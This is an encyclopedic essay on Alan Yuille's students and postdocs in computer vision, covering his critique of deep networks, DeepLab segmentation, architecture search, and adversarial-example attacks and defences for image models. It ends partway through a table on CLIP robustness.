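# Alan Yuille's influence on robustness research through his students and postdocs

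## Yuille's laboratory and his case against relying on deep networks

Alan Yuille is an English researcher in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that gets machines to interpret images. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Alan Yuille*, he earned a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 1976 and completed a doctorate on quantum gravity there in 1980 under Stephen Hawking. Two years later he changed fields and joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT. He moved to Harvard in 1986 and to the Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute in San Francisco in 1995. In 2002 he became a professor of statistics at UCLA, with joint appointments in psychology, computer science and psychiatry. Since 2016 he has been a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of cognitive science and computer science at Johns Hopkins University.

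His preferred way of thinking about vision is older than the systems that now dominate it. Yuille, in *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, a set of lecture slides from about 2020, treats seeing as computer graphics run backwards. A scene S gives rise to an image I, and the viewer has to work back from the image to the scene by Bayes' theorem:

P(S|I) = P(I|S) P(S) / P(I)

Here P(I|S) is the probability of getting this image from a given scene, and P(S) is the probability of the scene before seeing the image. A program of this sort needs a generative model, which describes how scenes produce images. A deep network is a neural network with many layers that doesn't need a generative model. It learns its internal features from data, through training that adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels people gave the training images. Yuille calls this "sophisticated regression". On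 the same slide he writes that, given a well-specified domain and enough labelled data, deep networks perform "much better than anything else".

### The people

Some of Yuille's students and postdocs built deep networks, including DeepLab, a widely used system for semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel of an image. Others studied robustness, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when someone alters its input or when the input differs from the training data.

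| Researcher | Role under Yuille | Main subject | Example of joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang-Chieh Chen | Doctoral student, UCLA | Semantic segmentation | DeepLab (journal version 2018) |
| Chenxi Liu | Doctoral student, Johns Hopkins | Automated design of deep networks | A search method for network designs (2018) |
| Qihang Yu | Doctoral student, Johns Hopkins | Segmentation, later image generation | A method for generating images (2025) |
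| Cihang Xie | Doctoral student, Johns Hopkins | Attacks on deep networks and defences | Attacks on segmentation and detection (2017) |
| Yuyin Zhou | Doctoral student, Johns Hopkins | Medical imaging, robustness | Attacks on segmentation and detection (2017) |
| Adam Kortylewski | Postdoc, Johns Hopkins | Compositional models | Recognition of partly hidden objects (2020) |

Xie names Yuille as his doctoral adviser on his web page. Xie and Zhou were both assistant professors at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in February 2026, according to *People*, the staff page of their research group, UCSC-VLAA. Yuille's collaborations have also lasted. ML Anthology's index of his publications, *Yuille, Alan*, lists papers from 2025 with Yu and Chen on image generation, with Kortylewski on answering questions about video, and with Xie.

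### The argument from finite datasets

Yuille and Liu made this criticism most fully in their opinion paper *Deep Nets: What have they ever done for Vision?* (2018). They posted it in May 2018, had revised it by January 2019, and published the final version in November 2020. The tests and arithmetic below follow the January 2019 version.

The argument starts with how researchers train and test a deep network. They have people label a collection of images, then train the network on one part and test it on another. A good score shows that what the network has learned carries over to new images from the same collection. Whether it carries over to the world depends on how well the collection represents the world, and Yuille and Liu doubt that any collection does. In Caltech101, an early dataset, a program could find the fish by looking for water, because no other object had water behind it. Later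 collections such as ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, reduced such biases without removing them. Labelling adds another bias, because researchers drift towards tasks with quick labels, such as drawing a box around an object, and away from slow ones, such as marking a person's joints. Rare situations also seldom appear in datasets. Those for self-driving cars, for example, almost never include a baby sitting in the road.

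Researchers call an image out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from the training images, for example in viewpoint, weather or context. Weichao Qiu and Yuille tested the effect of viewpoint alone using UnrealCV, a tool for changing one thing at a time in a computer-generated scene. They moved the camera around a sofa and ran Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on the resulting views. They measured average precision, which reaches 1 when a detector finds every object and raises no false alarms. From one side of the sofa, the score fell from 1.0 with the camera raised 30 degrees to 0.1 with it raised 60 degrees, the highest and lowest scores in the test. Averaged over the five sides tested, the score was about 0.84 at 30 degrees and 0.29 at 60. Few people photograph a sofa from near the ceiling, and Yuille and Liu suggest that the training images perhaps favoured certain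 views. These results come from one sofa and one detector, so they don't give a general failure rate, but they show how large a gap an ordinary test set can hide if it too contains few sofas seen from above.

The other well-known example concerns context. Jianyu Wang, working with Xie, Zhou, Yuille and others, pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. The deep network then labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu's explanation is that monkeys seldom carry guitars while humans often do, and that a thing near a monkey in a jungle is more likely to be a bird than a guitar. The network also labelled the monkey a human when a motorbike or a bicycle was pasted into similar pictures. This is weaker evidence than the sofa test, because it consists of three doctored pictures with no error rate, and because the guitar both supplies a misleading context and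 hides part of the monkey, which is called occlusion. But the pattern fits other cases that Yuille and Liu cite. In early image-captioning datasets, giraffes appeared only near trees, and captioning programs then failed to mention a giraffe in plain view when there was no tree nearby.

Deep networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples made during training, so that it learns to resist them. Yuille and Liu thought over-sensitivity to context was "a more serious challenge" than these attacks. They pointed out that any vision program is open to such attacks, and that most of the alternatives to deep networks would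 be much easier to fool.

### The combinatorial explosion

Yuille and Liu acknowledge that none of these failures need be fatal. If a dataset lacks sofas seen from above, one can add some. Their central claim is that for many real-world tasks, adding images will never cover enough cases because of a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible images multiplies with each independent factor, such as pose, lighting or background.

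Their example is a graphics program that draws a single object. It has 13 parameters, which set the camera's position, the lighting, the object's texture and so on. Let each take 1,000 values. The number of different images is then

1,000¹³ = (10³)¹³ = 10³⁹

A person who saw 30 images a second without sleeping would see roughly 10⁹ in a year. At that rate, it would take 10³⁰ years to see all the images of one object in front of a limited number of backgrounds. (Yuille and Liu write that the total is "10³⁰ orders of magnitude" larger than any existing dataset, evidently a slip for a factor of 10³⁰.) Each further object multiplies the total, and so does each way one object can partly hide another.

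This leads Yuille and Liu to ask how one can train a program on a finite dataset so that it performs well across the enormous range of images, and how one can test it when the test set can cover only a small fraction of that range. Standard practice has no good answer to either question, because it assumes that the training and test images are random samples large enough to represent everything that matters.

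The number of possible images does not prove the conclusion by itself. Nearby values of a lighting parameter give almost identical images, and a learner that knows texture and viewpoint vary independently does not need to see every texture from every viewpoint. Humans see a tiny fraction of the 10³⁹ images and can still recognise a sofa when looking down from a stepladder. Yuille and Liu make a similar point when they take human vision as the guide to a solution. The argument therefore depends mainly on a further claim about what deep networks learn. Yuille and Liu think of a deep network as a dictionary of templates, which stores many different image patterns and interpolates well between them but cannot go far beyond the patterns it has seen. If a network could instead learn features that "factorize" the visual world, representing viewpoint, texture and lighting separately, the combinatorial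 explosion would be much less of a problem. They called it an open issue whether deep networks can do this.

They also exempted some tasks altogether. They expected deep networks to be extremely successful on medical scans, which vary little in context. The pancreas, for example, always lies close to the duodenum. In his slides, Yuille describes a system from his group that detects pancreatic tumours in CT scans almost as well as an expert radiologist.

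### Two remedies

For training, Yuille and Liu looked to compositional models, which represent an object explicitly as parts in a spatial arrangement. A modest number of parts, with rules for combining them, can produce a huge number of arrangements. A program might therefore learn the parts and rules from limited data and still handle combinations it had never seen. Their best evidence came from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of distorted and overlapping letters that websites use to tell people from machines. Dileep George and colleagues had built a compositional model that read them well, while deep networks did much worse. The model detects parts of letters, proposes whole letters from them, and checks each proposal against the image, so it can attribute a missing stroke to another letter covering it.

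Letters are also about the easiest case for compositional models. Yuille and Liu admit that these models are hard to learn, since both the building blocks and the rules must be discovered, and researchers do not agree on what the rules should look like. Building a model that can also generate the images it interprets was feasible for little beyond faces, letters and regular textures. Kortylewski later responded by building the compositional model on a deep network's features instead of on raw pixels. In the longer term, Yuille and Liu hoped for models of cause and effect in the three-dimensional world, which they compare to Newton's laws. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' motions very accurately, but its epicycles had to be fitted to a lot of data, whereas Newton's laws needed few free parameters.

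Yuille and Liu propose testing systems for their worst failures and giving less weight to average scores. They take the idea from game theory in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter version of their paper published in The Gradient in 2019. They argue that an average over an unrepresentative dataset may mean very little, and that rare disasters matter most in a self-driving car or a cancer clinic. The method is simple when engineers know the hazards. For example, programs that judge depth from two cameras tend to fail on shiny or textureless surfaces, so a tester can use computer graphics to vary shininess and texture step by step and record where each program fails.

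Most visual tasks have no such short list of hazards. For those, Yuille and Liu propose a broader kind of adversarial attack, in which the attacker may place objects in front of the target or change its physical properties, provided that a human viewer would hardly be affected. In his slides, Yuille calls the tester an "adversarial examiner", who keeps changing the test images to probe for a model's weaknesses. The condition about human viewers has to keep the examiner from having so much freedom that it can defeat any system, or so little that it is back to using a fixed test set. In the *Gradient* version, Yuille and Liu concede that extending the strategy to the full variety of natural images "remains very challenging".

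### How the claim grew firmer

Yuille and Liu say they spend half their time criticising deep networks and the other half defending them, often against people who confidently claim that a deep network cannot do something it already does. They recall a 2011 workshop that Yuille organised with Aude Oliva, where participants disagreed enormously about the technique's prospects and Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, predicted that everyone would soon be using it. They write that "He was right" and call the successes since then extraordinary. They expected deep networks to be part of any eventual solution, alongside compositional and causal models.

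Between 2018 and 2020, though, the wording of their doubts changed. In the abstract of May 2018, Yuille and Liu wrote that methods like deep networks "may run into fundamental difficulties" with the complexity of natural images. They thought deep networks in their current form were unlikely to be the best long-term route to general-purpose machines, but that many aspects of them were likely to remain. By January 2019, they had added the combinatorial explosion to the abstract. In the final version, of November 2020, they called it "the fundamental problem of computer vision" and wrote that deep networks in their current form are "unlikely to be able to overcome" it. They also replaced the remark that many aspects would remain with a call to rethink how researchers benchmark vision programs, noting that poor evaluation has consequences outside the laboratory.

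The stronger version keeps the words "in their current form", which ties it to the networks of that time. The typical deep network Yuille and Liu had in mind learned a single task from images that people had labelled for it, and they counted this narrowness among its main limitations. That complaint has lost much of its force, because a single vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can answer in text, handles many tasks. The complaint about unfamiliar viewpoints and combinations is separate, because a network can handle many tasks and still fail on a sofa seen from above.

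## DeepLab and the students who built image-segmentation systems

Liang-Chieh Chen, Yuille's doctoral student at UCLA, first presented DeepLab at a conference in 2015 with George Papandreou, Iasonas Kokkinos, Kevin Murphy and Yuille. The same five people described a fuller version in *DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016), which took deep networks that could already name the main object in a photograph and adapted them to label every pixel. Such classification networks lose information about position because their layers shrink the image, typically 32-fold in each direction, so a photograph 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 16 positions wide. That is enough detail to tell that a picture contains a cat, but tracing the cat's tail requires much more.

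### From photograph to labelled pixels

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, known as a filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. In atrous convolution (from the French *à trous*, "with holes") the filter reads values that lie some distance apart:

y[i] = Σₖ x[i + r·k] w[k]

Here x is the input, w[k] are the filter's weights, y[i] is the output at position i, and r is the rate, which sets the spacing. A rate of 1 gives ordinary convolution. In two dimensions the same spacing applies in both directions, and a filter k positions wide spans k + (k − 1)(r − 1) positions. For a 3-by-3 filter at rate 12 this is

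3 + 2 × 11 = 25

The filter therefore covers 25 by 25 pixels with nine weights, where an ordinary filter of that size would need 625. (Strictly, it covers 25 by 25 pixels only when it runs on the image itself. DeepLab's wide filters run on a grid with one position for every eight pixels, so neighbouring samples lie 96 pixels apart in the photograph.)

Chen and colleagues removed the network's last two downsampling steps, which gave them features every 8 pixels instead of every 32, and spaced out the weights in later filters to compensate. They also found that wide, sparse filters needed little computation. One early version used a 7-by-7 filter at rate 4 and had 134.3 million parameters. Another used a 3-by-3 filter at rate 12, with three quarters of the filters removed from two layers, and had 20.5 million. It trained more than three times as fast and reached the same score.

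Objects also vary in size, so DeepLab applies four atrous filters to the same features in parallel, at rates 6, 12, 18 and 24, and combines their outputs. This lets it use both close detail and distant surroundings. Chen and colleagues call this method atrous spatial pyramid pooling.

The result, enlarged to the size of the photograph, puts objects in the right places but blurs their outlines. The last stage is a conditional random field, a probabilistic model that considers the labels of all the pixels together. DeepLab uses a form of it that Philipp Krähenbühl and Vladlen Koltun had published in 2011. The model gives each possible labelling x of the image an energy, and lower is better:

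E(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is −log P(xᵢ), where P(xᵢ) is the probability that the deep network gave to label xᵢ at pixel i. It penalises labels that the network thought unlikely. The second term is zero for two pixels with the same label. For two pixels with different labels it is

w₁ exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|²/2σα² − |Iᵢ − Iⱼ|²/2σβ²) + w₂ exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|²/2σγ²)

where p is a pixel's position, I is its colour, the w's are weights and the σ's set how quickly the penalty fades. Splitting two pixels is expensive when they are close together and alike in colour, so the cheapest place for a boundary is along a change of colour, which is usually the edge of the object. Nobody could check every labelling. DeepLab uses an approximation called mean-field inference, which repeatedly adjusts the label probabilities at each pixel in the light of those at the others. Ten rounds take about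 half a second.

Chen and colleagues tested DeepLab on PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark with 20 object categories plus background. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the program and the human labeller assigned to a category, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned to it, averaged over all categories. DeepLab scored 79.7% on the test set, the highest result at the time. The table shows how the score on a separate validation set rose as the team added components to a version built on ResNet-101, a widely used deep network.

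| Version | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted ResNet-101 | 68.72 | |
| + input at three sizes | 71.27 | 2.55 |
| + earlier training on COCO, another image collection | 73.28 | 2.01 |
| + random resizing of training images | 74.87 | 1.59 |
| + pooling at several rates | 76.35 | 1.48 |
| + conditional random field | 77.69 | 1.34 |

About two thirds of the gain came from extra data and extra image sizes, which other groups were using too. The table can't show what atrous convolution contributed, because the first row already includes it.

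### The random field goes

The random field was the part of DeepLab closest to Yuille's earlier probabilistic work. Chen and colleagues cite Davi Geiger and Yuille's 1991 segmentation framework among the older studies of mean-field inference. The random field encodes an explicit assumption about what labelled scenes look like, though it isn't a generative model of the kind Yuille favours.

The conditional random field became less valuable as the networks improved. It had added 3 to 5 points on the older VGG-16 network, but ResNet-101 without the field was already about as accurate near object boundaries as VGG-16 with it. The next version, DeepLabv3, dropped the field. In *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) reported that DeepLabv3 scored 85.7% on the PASCAL test set, and attributed the improvement mainly to a better training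 procedure and better treatment of scale. All four authors worked at Google, and Yuille was not among them. They also reported that DeepLabv3 still confused sofas with chairs and had difficulty with rare views of objects. A year later, Yuille and Liu emphasized unusual views of a sofa.

### Liu's searches and Yu's clusters

Chenxi Liu worked on neural architecture search, in which a program chooses the design of a deep network. The straightforward method is to train many candidates and keep the best, and one earlier system trained 20,000 networks on 500 processors over four days. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) began with small designs instead. Its program designs a cell, a module of up to five blocks that the finished network repeats many times. The program trains all 136 distinct one-block cells on a set of tiny photographs and fits a second model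 to predict a cell's accuracy from its description. It then adds a block in every possible way, trains only the 256 cells with the highest predicted accuracy, updates the predictor, and repeats the process until the cells have five blocks. This search trained 136 + 4 × 256 = 1,160 networks, while the earlier method needed 5,808 to reach the same accuracy. The predictor was mediocre at ranking cells larger than those it was trained on, with rank correlations mostly around 0.5, but this was evidently enough. A large network built from the winning cell classified 82.9% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, 0.2 points more than the earlier method's best.

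Yuille was a co-author, as he was when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Auto-DeepLab*, applied architecture search to segmentation. They trained one large network that contained all the candidates. Each connection computes a weighted mixture of eight possible operations,

Ō(H) = Σₖ αₖ Oₖ(H), with αₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ αₖ = 1

where H is the input, Oₖ are the operations and αₖ their shares. Further weights mix the possible routes through coarser and finer versions of the image. Because the shares vary continuously, ordinary training can adjust them. The program alternates between tuning the network's usual weights on one half of the training images and tuning the shares on the other half. At the end it keeps the strongest operations and the strongest route. The search took three days on a single graphics processor. The resulting network scored 82.1% on Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes,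 which equalled the hand-designed DeepLabv3+ with 55% less arithmetic.

Qihang Yu worked on panoptic segmentation, which labels categories and also separates individual objects, so that two parked cars get two outlines. Many systems for this task use a transformer, a type of deep network in which a limited set of vectors, one for each possible object, gathers information from the pixels. Each vector normally spreads its attention over thousands of pixels, and it takes a lot of training to narrow that attention. *kMaX-DeepLab* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assigns each pixel to the single vector that fits it best, then updates each vector with the features of its own pixels. This is almost exactly k-means, a classic clustering algorithm. With a standard ResNet-50, the change added 5.2 points of panoptic quality, which measures both how well a system finds objects and how accurately it outlines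 them. The best version reached 58.0% on COCO. Yuille and Chen were co-authors.

Liu did both of his search projects, and Yu did kMaX-DeepLab, as Google interns while at Johns Hopkins. By June 2024 Yu and Chen were at ByteDance, working on image generation. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced TiTok, which compresses an image into a short string of codes, or tokens. Earlier methods tied each token to a square of the image, so neighbouring patches of blue sky each needed their own. TiTok's tokens have no fixed location, and 32 of them can represent a 256 by 256 pixel image, for which earlier methods needed 256 or 1,024. At 512 by 512 pixels, a generator using TiTok made images 410 times as fast as a leading rival, with a slightly better quality score.

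Yuille wrote *Beyond Next-Token* (2025) with Yu, Chen and three others, though he had no part in TiTok. It covers generators that produce an image one token at a time, as a language model produces text. Unlike a word, a small patch of an image often means nothing by itself, and a generator can predict each patch correctly and still produce a blurry picture. As a remedy, *Beyond Next-Token* proposes next-X prediction, which lets the model predict units other than single patches.

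All of this work was aimed at improving accuracy, speed or image quality, not robustness. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that DeepLab segments objects "robustly", but they meant objects of different sizes.

### Blur, noise and weather

Outside researchers did the robustness testing. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) trained many versions of DeepLabv3+ on clean images and tested them on almost 400,000 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, camera noise, snow and fog. They also changed one component at a time and retrained, which makes the study more informative than a plain ranking. The table gives some of their Cityscapes scores, averaged over several levels of severity (for noise, only the three mildest of five).

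| Model | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (best standard version) | 78.6 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| The same without atrous convolution in its main network | 77.9 | 57.9 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 61.1 |
| The same with an automatically designed module | 78.8 | 59.4 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 64.0 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 53.2 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 34.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 58.4 | 5.5 | 12.4 | 67.9 |

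Noise and snow nearly destroy DeepLabv3+'s segmentation, though in snow it does no worse than the two rivals. Atrous convolution, which Chen and colleagues had adopted for accuracy, also protected against noise. It helped against blur on Cityscapes but not on PASCAL VOC. The versions of DeepLabv3+ that scored better on clean images usually held up better on corrupted ones too, so work on accuracy did bring some robustness.

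The automatically designed module is the exception, and it bears directly on Liu's research. Chen and others at Google found it in 2018 with a search that rewarded accuracy on clean images. Of the three DeepLab variants, it has the best score on clean images and the worst scores under noise and snow. Kamann and Rother conclude that such designs tend to overfit to clean data, and suggest searching on damaged images instead. Auto-DeepLab also came from a search that rewarded only performance on clean images, so it may have the same weakness. But Kamann and Rother didn't test it, and its search used a different method on a different part of the network.

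*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger survey, suggests that the problem outlasted DeepLab. It covers 76 segmentation models and scores each by its worst result across 15 kinds of image damage. Over the years, robustness had risen more slowly than accuracy on ordinary test images. DeepLabv3 generalised poorly. Models built on transformers did significantly better than those built on convolutions. This matters for Yuille's argument because it means that a change of design within deep learning can improve robustness somewhat. Even InternImage, which generalised best, lost a lot of accuracy on damaged images.

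*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on artificially damaged street scenes with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. The average scores correlated well (0.76), as did the scores for snow (0.87). The correlation was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. The fog column above is therefore weak evidence about driving in real fog. These correlations also show only that models tend to rank in the same order, not that they lose the same amount of accuracy.

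### Builder and critic

Liu posted his first paper on neural architecture search in December 2017, the critique with Yuille in May 2018 and Auto-DeepLab in January 2019. He was criticising deep networks while designing better ones, and Yuille co-authored all three papers.

The critique and the segmentation work contradict each other less than their dates suggest. The critique was about what benchmarks represent, which a score of 82.1% on Cityscapes can't settle. Yuille and Liu also wanted new approaches to build on the successes of deep networks, so a critic had good reason to keep improving those networks. The tests on damaged images don't prove the critique right either. They add blur or snow but leave the scene unchanged, so they don't cover unusual viewpoints or unusual combinations of objects.

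The critique is harder to reconcile with how the systems were made. Architecture search automates the pursuit of a higher average score on a fixed dataset, the measure Yuille and Liu distrusted. DeepLab's wide filters present a similar problem because they are meant to take in more of an object's surroundings, and oversensitivity to surroundings was one of Yuille and Liu's main complaints. Kamann and Rother did not move objects into odd settings, so it is still unclear whether wider filters make that fault worse.

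The Google internships may explain part of this, since an intern joins a team that already has its benchmarks. But the pattern continued after Yuille and Liu called for better benchmarking in November 2020. Less than two years later, Yuille co-wrote kMaX-DeepLab, whose main results were average scores on COCO, Cityscapes and a third standard dataset.

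## Cihang Xie, Yuyin Zhou and defences against adversarial images

Cihang Xie and Yuyin Zhou were doctoral students in Yuille's group at Johns Hopkins when they began working on adversarial examples. By 2017 researchers knew that a change too small to see could make a deep network name the wrong object in a photograph. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), including Zhou and Yuille, showed in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* that networks for segmentation and object detection have the same weakness. These networks might have been expected to be harder to fool, because an attacker has to cause errors all over the picture, not just one wrong label.

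Adversarial changes to 736 test photographs lowered one segmentation network's mean intersection over union from 65.5% to 4.1%. The mean average precision of Faster R-CNN, the detector from the sofa test, fell from 69.1% to 5.9%. When the team shuffled the same changes randomly across each picture, the scores returned almost to normal, at 65.5% and 68.7%, so the damage came from the exact pattern of the changes, not their size. Images altered to fool one network also lowered the scores of others to some extent, especially those of the same design, so keeping a network's details secret gives only partial protection.

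### Random resizing

If an attack depends on an exact pattern, moving the picture slightly might spoil it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, built a defence on this idea and published it at a conference in 2018. Their program takes an image 299 pixels wide and high, enlarges it to a random size r between 299 and 330, and places it at random in a 331-pixel square, with zeros filling the border. An image of size r fits in (332 − r)² positions, so the number of possible versions is

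33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

The defence does not require retraining the network. Xie and colleagues chose 5,000 photographs that all their test networks classified correctly. With the random layers added, the networks still classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of them correctly. The team then tested the Inception-v3 network against attacks that did not account for the new layers. Under a strong attack that refines its changes over many steps, the network's accuracy was 0% without the defence and 96.9% with it. Against a cruder one-step attack, the defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. To better resist one-step attacks, the team combined random resizing with an adversarially trained network.

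They entered the combination in Google Brain's contest at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that a researcher who tests a new defence may have missed the attack that breaks it. The organisers therefore had independent teams write the attacks and the defences, and ran them against each other on 5,000 secret images. Xie's team came second of 107, with a normalised score of 0.924. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773, which would have put it 56th.

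Every defence in the contest received the same altered images, so no attack was tailored to a particular defence. Xie and colleagues had considered an attacker who allowed for all 12,528 versions at once, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they tried left the defence with 32.8% accuracy. Three months after they posted their paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced that to 0.0% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Yuille and Liu acknowledged in their critique that Athalye had "successfully circumvented this defense". The episode supports Yuille's case for worst-case testing.

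### Adversarial training and feature denoising

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from the same conference. They could not weaken the claims of two, and both of those used adversarial training. Xie's next defence used it as well. In mathematical terms, adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and f the network. L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over the training images. δ is the change to the image, and ε is the most that any colour value may change. The inner part finds the permitted change that increases L the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average of L under those changes. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a series of small steps.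 Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack that the researchers used.

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) took 30 of these steps before each adjustment of the weights, so training needed about 30 times as much computation as usual. Training ResNet-152, a standard network with 152 layers, took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

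Their new idea came from looking inside the network. A change that is tiny in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, until features respond strongly in parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. In one example, the network took a digital clock for a space heater. Xie and colleagues added blocks that smooth the features at four points in the network. The best version replaces the feature xᵢ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

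yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

In this formula, f is a weight that depends on the two features, and C rescales the total. Similar features reinforce one another, while isolated noise tends to average out. Smoothing can also remove useful detail, so the block adds its result back to the original features and learns to balance the two.

The team tested the networks on ImageNet and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16 on a 256-level scale. The attacker knew everything about the network, including the new blocks.

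| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | After a 10-step attack (%) | After a 2,000-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 78.9 | – | – |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| The same with denoising blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 42.6 |

The new system doubled the best earlier result under the 10-step attack, from 27.9% to 55.7%. But 24.6 of the 27.8 points gained came from the larger network and the team's better adversarial training, and only 3.2 from the denoising blocks. The attacks also aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. Athalye and colleagues point out that attacks that accept any wrong label are harder to defend against.

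A network based on the method came first in the next contest, in 2018. It faced 48 unknown attackers, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified all 48 altered versions correctly. The network scored 50.6%, the runner-up scored 40.8%, and no other team reached 10%.

However, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of the network with denoising blocks on clean images from 79.1% to 65.3%. Kurakin and colleagues also note that a network trained to resist small changes to each pixel may not resist large changes to the background. This matters for Yuille and Liu's complaint about context, because pasting a guitar over a monkey changes many pixels by far more than 16 levels.

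Xie developed feature denoising as an intern at Facebook with Kaiming He, the main inventor of ResNet. His mentors there also included Laurens van der Maaten and Judy Hoffman. Xie moved to Google in June 2019, where his mentors included Quoc Le, Mingxing Tan and Boqing Gong. His CV from about 2020 gives these details and lists 14 published papers, all co-authored with Yuille. It also lists him as a teaching assistant for Yuille's course "Vision as Bayesian Inference".

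### Better accuracy from adversarial images

At Google, Xie asked whether adversarial examples could instead improve a network's performance on ordinary images. Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images had usually reduced accuracy on clean images when the dataset was large. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that the cause was batch normalization, which rescales a network's features using their mean and variance across a batch of training images. Clean and adversarial images produce features with different statistics, so a shared mean and variance fit neither group well.

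Their method, AdvProp, therefore keeps two sets of normalization layers, one for each kind of image, while both kinds share all the other weights. For each clean batch, the program makes an adversarial copy, runs each batch through its own normalization layers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses:

min over θ of E[ L(x, y) + max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

L(x, y) is the loss on image x with label y. After training, the program discards the layers for adversarial images, so the finished network needs no extra computation to run. The table gives results for EfficientNet-B7, the most accurate ImageNet network of its time among those trained without extra data.

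| Test set | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-A, unaltered but difficult photographs, accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 44.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, images without their usual textures, accuracy (%) | 21.8 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet-C, blur, noise, weather and similar damage, error score (lower is better) | 59.4 | 52.9 |

A larger network reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, beating a model with 9.4 times as many parameters that had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. Small networks gained less, and those below the middle of the EfficientNet range improved by at most 0.4 points on ImageNet.

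AdvProp was not meant as a defence, and it used much weaker attacks, with changes of at most 4 levels. It is relevant to robustness because training on these tiny artificial changes improved the network's results on fog, occlusion and missing textures, as the lower rows of the table show. This is evidence against a strict reading of Yuille and Liu's picture of a network as a dictionary of templates, though the improved network still got more than half of the ImageNet-A photographs wrong. AdvProp also requires a lot of computation, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which aimed to reduce this, found that the original method lost much of its accuracy when training was simply shortened.

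### Transformers and fair comparisons

Around 2020, transformers began to rival convolutional neural networks (CNNs) at recognising images, and several studies reported that they were also more robust. Yutong Bai, Jieru Mei, Yuille and Xie questioned those reports in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). The studies had compared networks of different sizes and had trained the transformers with different recipes from the CNNs. Training recipes include choices such as how heavily to distort the training images, which can itself make a network more robust. Without matching recipes, nobody could tell whether the difference in robustness came from the design or the training.

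Once Bai and her co-authors matched the conditions, convolutional networks could resist adversarial attacks as well as transformers. Transformers kept an advantage on out-of-distribution images, which the team attributed largely to their design. Zeyu Wang, Bai, Zhou and Xie challenged that conclusion in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022). They borrowed three features of transformers that don't involve attention: cutting the image into patches at the start, using larger filters, and removing some of the activation and normalization layers. The resulting convolutional networks matched or beat transformers on out-of-distribution images. The two studies suggest that robustness depends less on the broad type of network than on its training and some fairly simple design choices.

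### Defending vision-language models

Many vision-language models rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without special training by choosing the category name that fits it best, but it is very easy to fool. Two earlier defences, TeCoA and FARE, briefly applied adversarial training on ImageNet to a finished CLIP model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial training from the start, on a very large collection of web images and captions. The table shows ImageNet accuracy before and after an attack that can change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

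| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million image-caption pairs | 76.6 | 0 |
| FARE (more robust version) | The same, then ImageNet | 70.8 | 35.4 |
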